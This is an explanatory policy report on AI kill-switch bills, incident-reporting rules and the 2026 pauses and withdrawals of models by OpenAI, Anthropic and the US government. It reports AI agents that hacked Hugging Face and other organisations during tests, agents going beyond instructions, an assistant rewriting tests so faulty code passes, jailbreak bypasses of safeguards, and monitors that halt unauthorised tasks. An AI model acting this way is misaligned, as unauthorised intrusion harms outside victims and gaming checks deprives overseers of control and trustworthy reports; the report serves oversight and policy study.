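A federal bill would create a similar power nationwide. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

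These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, or another proportionate one, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

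- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second event is clear but comes late, because ten people have already died. The other three can occur before anyone is harmed, so they are much better warnings. But the fourth is extremely broad. An assistant that rewrites a customer's tests so that faulty code passes is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, though this is closer to an everyday annoyance than an emergency. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would still have to decide which of many small incidents deserved an order.

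The definition is too narrow in one respect. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. The Department could argue that the test was no longer internal once the agents reached the open internet. It would have more difficulty with the model being unreleased, because the bill applies to companies that offer the technology to others.

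The appeal process favours the government. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so the company could wait a week without getting a reply. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

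More seriously, the bill doesn't specify when an order ends. The 48-hour limit would usually expire before a company had repaired anything. Anthropic needed almost three weeks to fully restore the models it withdrew in June. Under the bill, a company that fixed its model on day ten would have no formal way to ask the Secretary to let it resume, so California's plan is clearly better on this point.

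The bill does more than most laws to preserve evidence and inform users. A company under an order would have to save the model and its operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would verify this and report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered. But non-public information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would have to be able to stop and to obey orders, but the bill doesn't require them to publish their own stopping conditions.

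Perez adds that the bill does not cover the servers, chips or power supply that a model runs on, and does not specify an order for applying its measures. The order could matter a great deal with an AI agent, because the agent's program can keep running after the model has stopped.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Three other representatives had outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, a week before 26 November. Bureau of AI reports that the rival bill would require safety frameworks and let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

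Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. An outline from 19 November would instead keep state laws that give more protection. The original version doesn't list emergency shutdowns among the three areas, so California might still be able to order one if Congress adopted it. But the state might have trouble collecting the evidence to justify a shutdown, because under its plan officials would get much of their information about dangerous models from independent testers.

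## How does the list compare with incident reporting?

A provider writes a registry entry before anything has gone wrong, and an incident report afterwards. The report, which usually goes to a government office, describes what happened but may leave out whether the provider should have suspended the service.

The registry and incident reports would both be more useful if every report had to refer to the registry. Suppose that in May the coding assistant from entry 7 breaks into three outside systems within a week. In its report, the company would name the trigger (entry 7, version 3) and state when the third case counted and when the assistant went offline, so readers could check whether it met its four-hour deadline. In June the assistant copies one customer's private code into another customer's project. No entry covers this, and the company would have to state that in its report. It would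 then have, say, 30 days to add entry 13, on leaks between customers, or publish its reasons for not adding one.

An event can also fall just short of a trigger. If two break-ins in a week disabled a hospital's appointment system, the report would cite entry 7 and give the count as two, and readers could reasonably ask whether the threshold of three is too high. A company would often rather report that no entry applied than admit it had missed a deadline, so someone outside the company should be able to dispute that claim.

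California has been slow to change which incidents must be reported. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI itself asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the Governor cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments, and recommended wider reporting. By early December, the law had not changed. A company can amend its own list much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which is a good reason to give the company a deadline.

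### Who must report, and how fast

SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly analysis. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and urgent ones to law enforcement or another authority that can respond. Members of the public can also report incidents. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Developers don't have to state whether they had a rule for stopping the model or whether they followed one.

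CalMatters reports that the November recommendations would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. Governor Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

Even a 48-hour reporting deadline is too long to interrupt most attacks. OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A report sent after 48 hours would have reached officials when the intrusion was nearly over. OpenAI could not have sent one anyway, because it did not yet know its own agents were responsible. A shorter window would mostly help officials warn other possible victims. Stopping an attack in progress requires a window closer to the four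 hours in entry 7.

The EU sets separate incident-reporting deadlines for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the first set, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) lists the second.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
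| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | An annual report |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers, to the national authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No reports |
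| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No reports |

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it finds that the system probably caused it. The deadlines in the table run from when the provider learns of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first, and must then investigate and correct the fault. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

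The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This favours suspension over a hurried repair, because investigators can still examine a system that is merely offline.

Article 73 probably has little effect yet. The European Commission gave August 2026 as its starting date, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the July amendment postponed the main rules for those (Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 will generally have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

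The rules for general-purpose models matter more for a coding assistant. If its break-ins amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider would have five days to tell the AI Office. It would then send updates every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. That report would be a natural place to name the trigger and any amendment to it, because by then the provider should know what went wrong.

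### What the public can read

Customers will see very little of this, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's Public Records Act. State legislators and the governor can see the reports' contents, but companies may have material redacted as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Perez notes that this report will be anonymised and aggregated, so customers won't be able to compare an incident with a particular provider's triggers.

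Vietnam has a single national portal that receives incident reports, but it publishes other material, such as sanctions, and not the reports themselves.

The public therefore depends on journalists and on what companies choose to disclose. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

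A provider could still publish an activation record with the entry number, the date and the action taken, and give the technical details only to the regulator.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez's figures on missing legal authority and technology come from the AI Incident Database, the best-known public catalogue of AI harms. A nonprofit maintains it, and it is modelled on aviation safety registries. Perez used 80 incidents from the May 2026 edition to develop the classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

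| Outcome | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| A company decided to stop the system | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| An infrastructure provider, such as a platform or cloud company, cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system worked | 32 |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because nobody had the legal authority to require or carry out one | 506 |
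| No stop, because the technology was missing | 126 |

The first five rows add up to 241 stops. Nothing stopped the system in the 972 incidents in the last three rows, which make up 80% of the total. Built-in cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop. A provider's registry would mainly apply to the first row, which covers about 6% of all the incidents. One example is from 2016, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist and antisemitic messages and the company withdrew it within a day.

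Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop. Perez did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The distinction between these cases isn't obvious, and it matters for a registry because many triggers, including entry 7, take effect only after some harm has happened. Some of the 972 incidents may therefore have ended in the kind of suspension a registry would require.

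The database also contains only publicly reported incidents. Deepfakes and misinformation attract attention, but if a company quietly stops a system before it hurts anyone, the case may never appear. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how often harmful AI systems go unstopped. Activation records would fill part of this gap, because they would include successful suspensions that nobody outside the company had noticed.

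Only 120 of the incidents involved systems acting largely on their own, and two-thirds of those involved physical harm. These systems were stopped in 32% of cases, compared with 18% for the least autonomous systems, but the two models were especially unreliable at judging autonomy.

### How reliable are the figures?

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Adjusted for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Perez points out that this adjustment lowers scores sharply when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

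Two models can also give the same wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 incidents where the models had agreed and changed the answer for five. The 24 were chosen because they were hard, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower.

The finding that most incidents had no stop is fairly robust. The share was 83% among the 677 incidents that the models classified identically and that needed no correction or special rule. The split between legal and technical gaps is much less robust, because it depends on Perez's convention of counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. When Perez reverses the 78 cases in which this convention settled a disagreement between the models, the legal share of the 632 gaps falls from 80% to no lower than 68%.

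But the models had often applied the convention themselves. It appeared in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all of those counted as technical, the legal share would fall to 41% (257 of 632), and missing technology would become the more common problem. This calculation is rough because Perez found the 249 cases by searching the explanations for certain words. It is also an extreme case, because a law requiring platforms to remove such content would presumably help with some of those gaps.

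### Which failures could a list have changed?

A list of triggers seems most likely to help in cases like the 340 where somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. It would supply a deadline, a responsible person and a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

The study doesn't show that a list would have changed any of these cases, because Perez did not classify why the stops went unused. If the provider never noticed the harm, the trigger on its list would not have fired. If the harm happened once and was over in a minute, a rule that requires three cases would not have applied. Perez also counts a stop as available when any party could have used it, including a court or regulator with the legal power to do so, and a provider's list would not bind either of them.

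The number 340 is uncertain. The models disagreed in 273 of the 972 incidents over whether a stop had been available. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, which works against the article's argument that the law lacks stopping powers. The models agreed on 469 of the 632 absent stops, so at most 163 of the disputed cases are in that group and at least 110 are among the 340.

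In a typical dispute, an operator could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to. Perez has to decide whether that stop was unused or absent, but the distinction matters little for a registry, because a company that can switch off its own system can promise to do so without waiting for a new law. Some of the 506 legal gaps are therefore also candidates for a registry.

American courts used the COMPAS program for years in bail and sentencing decisions despite documented inaccuracy and racial skew. Its developer could have published an error rate at which it would withdraw the program, though it might well have chosen a rate it never expected to reach. A list of suspension conditions would not help against a fake video made with an open-weight model on someone's own computer.

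Even some of the 126 technical gaps might qualify. Eighteen involved chatbots and similar systems that contributed to physical harm, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. The company may have had no reliable way to interrupt the dangerous conversation, but it could presumably have taken the chatbot offline before the next one. A list can't supply a missing brake for a car or a robot, but an entry that names an action would at least force the company to find out whether it can take that action.

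A better estimate would require recording, for each incident, when the provider learned of the harm, whether it could have suspended the service, and whether more people were hurt afterwards. A provider's triggers could have made a difference only where harm continued after the provider knew about it.

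## Did the stops of 2026 follow published conditions?

Most of the stops of 2026 did not follow published conditions. OpenAI had published rules that covered parts of two of its stops. The other pauses and withdrawals followed events or judgments that no company or government had publicly named beforehand as a reason to stop. The stop that affected customers most, when everyone lost access to a newly released model, came from a US government directive that was still unpublished in October.

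### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair security flaws.

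Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day and left its other models online.

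CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and did not cover Americans abroad, so Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, which left no time to build one. Checking the nationality of business customers' users would have been harder still, because a provider often sees only the company's account.

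In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls that check users' nationality. A provider with such controls in June could have kept its American customers online.

### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

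Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It had seen no evidence that anyone had used a bypass to cause harm, and nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

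The government published no reply. The best argument for its side comes from the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, which notes that Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so if people could easily get past them, the public would have something close to the model that Anthropic had decided to withhold.

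The disagreement is about whether a narrow bypass is a sign that a broad one will follow. The suspension did very little to keep people from getting what the Amazon researchers obtained, since older Anthropic models that could do the same things stayed online throughout. But the safeguards had been in public use for only three days, and Anthropic thought that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who expected one soon had some reason to act early. Still, a registry entry that required suspension after any bypass would keep every model permanently offline, because no developer can prevent them all.

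### How the two models came back

The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change.

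In between, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the restored service was slightly more restricted than the original.

Nobody outside the negotiations knew beforehand that the service could return only with a better classifier, or how good that classifier had to be. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring, but it makes it harder to tell which standard the old safeguards had failed.

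Anthropic then proposed a partial remedy. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score the severity of a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can already do;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion and fairly low on the second. It might score higher on the third, because the method apparently required little skill. A published score could have given the two sides something more specific to argue about in June.

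It still wouldn't be a suspension trigger, because Anthropic doesn't promise to take the model offline even for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids. Anthropic promises only to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately once it has confirmed the severity. The first versions of entry 7 had the same weakness, in that the duty began only at confirmation.

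### An earlier stop, in 2025

OpenAI had already withdrawn part of a consumer service in April 2025, without any government involvement. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began rolling back the update, which took about a day.

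Nobody lost access to ChatGPT, because the older version replaced the newer one. A rollback is therefore much less disruptive than what happened to Fable 5, although customers can still notice the difference.

OpenAI acted on users' complaints and its own monitoring, and no published threshold required it to. Its public guide to model behaviour already discouraged flattery, but OpenAI had not committed to withdrawing a model that didn't follow the guide. Its *Preparedness Framework* didn't apply either, since flattery isn't a biological, cyber or self-improvement risk. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the measurable results looked good, and afterwards promised to let such concerns block a launch even when it couldn't measure them. But this is another condition on launching models, and a rule for withdrawing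 them would be more useful to people already using them.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring, then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. It held back certain larger runs for longer. The biggest restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and some small experiments were still paused on 1 September.

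The framework had no rule that a break-in during testing should pause training, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the company's response as keeping an old promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety. Hardly anyone could use that promise to predict a particular pause, because it doesn't specify the action or how anyone would know that abilities had outpaced safety.

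The August decision about Astra more plausibly followed a published condition. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that it was pausing some internal work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. This is roughly right, although OpenAI wasn't yet sure that Astra had reached the level at which the framework requires a halt.

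On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the public launch on 3 September. If the company had waited for certainty before acting, the halt required by its framework would have begun on 1 September. Because it had acted early, it could declare on that day that the conditions for both halting and resuming had been met.

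That is a sensible way to behave, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. OpenAI published some test results, but not the scores Astra had needed. In tests of misuse for hacking, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were other safeguards behind the model's own refusals. If OpenAI had announced in early August that Astra must refuse at least 90%, readers could have confirmed in September that it had passed. Without a figure set beforehand, a company can decide that whatever score it has achieved is sufficient.

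Customers kept their access to OpenAI's existing models throughout. OpenAI defended this as safe, saying its tests after the incident suggested that the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the break-in. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgment, made afterwards.

### Anthropic's quieter pause

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said on 14 August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Just over two weeks later, it disclosed the training pause that had followed the incidents reported in late July.

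Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the enclosed environments in which its models train. The company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set security exit criteria for those teams. For people with access to them, these criteria were an improvement on a condition such as "when we are satisfied".

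The August statement and the September disclosure can both be true, since the pauses affected only some training environments. But someone reading the August statement would hardly have guessed that Anthropic had probably already begun the pauses. An activation record published within two days, as entry 7 requires, would have prevented this confusion.

The incidents rarely led to a stop that the public could see. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six events between July and September. In five of them, AI systems hacked or apparently tried to hack outsiders, and the sixth is OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic discovered only after reviewing 141,000 test runs that its models had broken into three organisations. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

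Entry 7 doesn't apply to these break-ins because it covers the assistant that customers use, and Anthropic and Google found the break-ins in tests. Three organisations would otherwise be enough cases, provided that the break-ins had all occurred within a week. A provider could extend the entry to testing, but it should then also state whether trouble in a test is enough to take the public service offline. The answer isn't obvious, because tests and public services often run with different safeguards. Extending the entry wouldn't have stopped the break-ins in May, because a trigger can't interrupt events that a company discovers four months later.

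### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI paused training again and then withheld a model. According to Scripps News, the training pause followed cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

OpenAI's thirty-minute rule from August appears to cover the training run in this incident, but staff halted the run much later than the rule allows. No published rule required the wider pause in training that followed.

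On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Its researchers had raised concerns, and Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is useful but can lead it to do things nobody authorised. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model so far, partly because it was much better at staying within its instructions. A new version can evidently lose some of that improvement quickly, so a registry entry for an exact model version needs a rule for what happens when an update replaces it.

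Outsiders welcomed the decision but couldn't tell how OpenAI had made it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford noted that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He argued that such decisions shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold a model that had missed its safety threshold. But he added that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

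OpenAI could fairly easily have explained more. For the original Astra, it had published a test with decoy targets, which measured whether the model would try to break into surrounding systems when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of those tests and Astra never did. Both were tested without the safeguards used on the public service. If OpenAI had published the same figure for GPT-6.1, along with the figure it needed to meet "the bar", other people could have checked whether it did.

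### What would end Anthropic's November pause?

On 30 November Amodei announced three delays that news reports have sometimes treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, and postponed the early training of its next model.

Anthropic says it will end the release pause when it has improved its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This condition is more informative than OpenAI's "bar" because it names what has to improve and gives a reason, but Amodei didn't say what the standard is. Anthropic can evidently measure this kind of progress, at least for known attacks, since it reported in June that a new classifier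 blocked one technique in over 99% of cases.

The training delay runs for at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, nothing had gone wrong, and the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Outsiders will know in January whether training has been postponed again, but they won't be able to tell whether Anthropic is satisfied for good reasons.

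None of these delays followed a published condition, and customers kept the models they already had. Anthropic's investors didn't seem to mind its delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence that caution is good for business.

Anthropic also announced one rule with a number in it. For an experimental period, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Outsiders can't see the research, so they have to trust the company to follow the rule. But employees will know exactly when someone has broken it, which they couldn't know for most of the year's other conditions.

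### How far does a stop reach?

A model turned off on a company's own website may still be running elsewhere. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services the next day, but for the cloud platforms it promised only to restore access "as quickly as possible". A suspension also has to go through these companies. If entry 7 sets a four-hour deadline, it should state whether the deadline covers every platform that offers the assistant, and the provider should have tested how long suspension takes on each one.

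Some customers are further removed from the provider because they reach its models through another company. Vercel, which helps developers run websites, offers a gateway to models from many providers. In June it told its users that it had suspended Fable 5 for all of them and didn't know if or when access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. Those users may have had customers of their own, who would have known even less about why something had stopped working.

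The programmer Simon Willison recorded a last successful request to Fable 5 before the service began returning an error. Such an interruption is a nuisance for someone asking a question, but it could be much worse for software in the middle of a long task. An assistant moving a company's records to a new database, for example, might leave half of them in each place. Waiting for every task to finish would avoid this, but it would let a dangerous model keep working, possibly for hours. A registry entry could instead allow software a few minutes to save its progress, unless the tasks themselves are the danger.

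Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports widespread frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries. Some customers had been using the models to find and repair software flaws. Those flaws remained while the models were offline, so the suspension may have increased one security risk while reducing another. Customers could still switch to Anthropic's older models, though these were less capable at this work. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards.

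Governments and developers cannot withdraw open-weight models once people have copied them to their own computers. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the Amazon finding, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which generally publishes its models' parameters. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in an evening, but neither the government nor Moonshot could delete those copies of a published model. A stolen model presents the same problem, so Anthropic's work on protecting its parameters also protects its ability to suspend a service later.

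Agents that are already running are harder to stop because several parties may each control only part of what they do. Perez reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July test and that about 700 of them helped compromise Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face could block the intrusion but could not switch off the agents. OpenAI could have switched them off, but it didn't yet know that they were its own. Taking ChatGPT offline would have made no difference, because the agents were part of an internal test. A registry limited to public services would not cover this kind of danger.

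With Astra, OpenAI has added a much smaller kind of stop. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically halt a task that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If another company's software is using the model, the task stops without that option, presumably because there may be nobody to ask. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

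Monitors that halt individual tasks cause far less disruption than a suspension, and they can act before the damage is done. A registry could also use the rate of halted tasks as a measurement. If the rate rises from its normal one task in 100,000 to one in 1,000, something has probably gone wrong with the model, its users or the monitors. A provider could promise to investigate such a rise within a day and to restrict the service if it finds no harmless explanation.

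### The stops compared

The comparison also includes GPT-5.6. OpenAI delayed its full release in June at the government's request, but did so under protest, according to Perez. The request was based on voluntary agreements. The general release followed on 9 July. In the table, "partly" means that a published rule covered some of what the company did.

| Kind of stop | Case | Who decided | How long | What allowed, or would allow, a return | Published trigger? |
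| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback of a running service | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | Began three days after full release and took about a day | The older version took over | No |
| Suspended service | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else | 19 days for Fable 5 | A new classifier, then the end of the controls | No |
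| Withheld release | GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Until 9 July | Not published | No |
| Withheld release and paused internal work | GPT-6 Astra, August | OpenAI | 27 days from announcement to launch | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient | Partly |
| Withheld release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | No date given | Meeting OpenAI's "bar" | No |
| Withheld release | New Anthropic models, November | Anthropic | No date given | Better misuse classifiers | No |
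| Paused training | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for some runs | Stronger isolation, monitoring and security | No |
| Paused training | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic | Several weeks | Real-time monitoring and stronger test environments | No |
| Paused training | OpenAI, September | OpenAI | No date given | Confidence in additional safeguards | Partly |
| Delayed training | Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Satisfaction with progress by January | No |

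## Are stated conditions enforced, and who can check?

Almost nobody outside the AI companies enforces the conditions those companies publish. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but no such fine appears to have become public by early December 2026. Researchers have graded companies' promises several times, mostly using documents the companies wrote.

Entry 7 requires a company to take its coding assistant offline after three break-ins in seven days. The company could get around it in five ways:

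- It never measures the condition, for example because it doesn't look for break-ins.
- It counts the third break-in and leaves the assistant online.
- It interprets the condition away, perhaps by deciding that nobody can break into a system without a password.
- It claims an exception, such as that a competitor's assistant is just as dangerous.
- It rewrites the entry after the second break-in, so that the threshold is ten by the time the third occurs.

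There is a documented or alleged AI example of nearly all of these, though most involve the training or launch of a model.

### Conditions that nobody measured or acted on

The OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in relied on the models being unable to reach the internet. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm this. The isolation was an assumption, not a published trigger, but a trigger can fail in the same way, because a company that assumes its assistant can't reach outside systems has little reason to count how often it does.

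Gallagher describes a second possible example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Google has promised to evaluate a model again when an update materially improves its performance. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

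If Google did the further evaluations before the update, it met its condition but didn't show anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether it did them.

The clearest allegation that a company met a condition and didn't act on it also concerns the Hugging Face break-in. Several safety experts thought the models involved had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. But he also saw room for dispute, because the framework requires a model at the Critical level to find flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used in the break-in may not have been severe enough.

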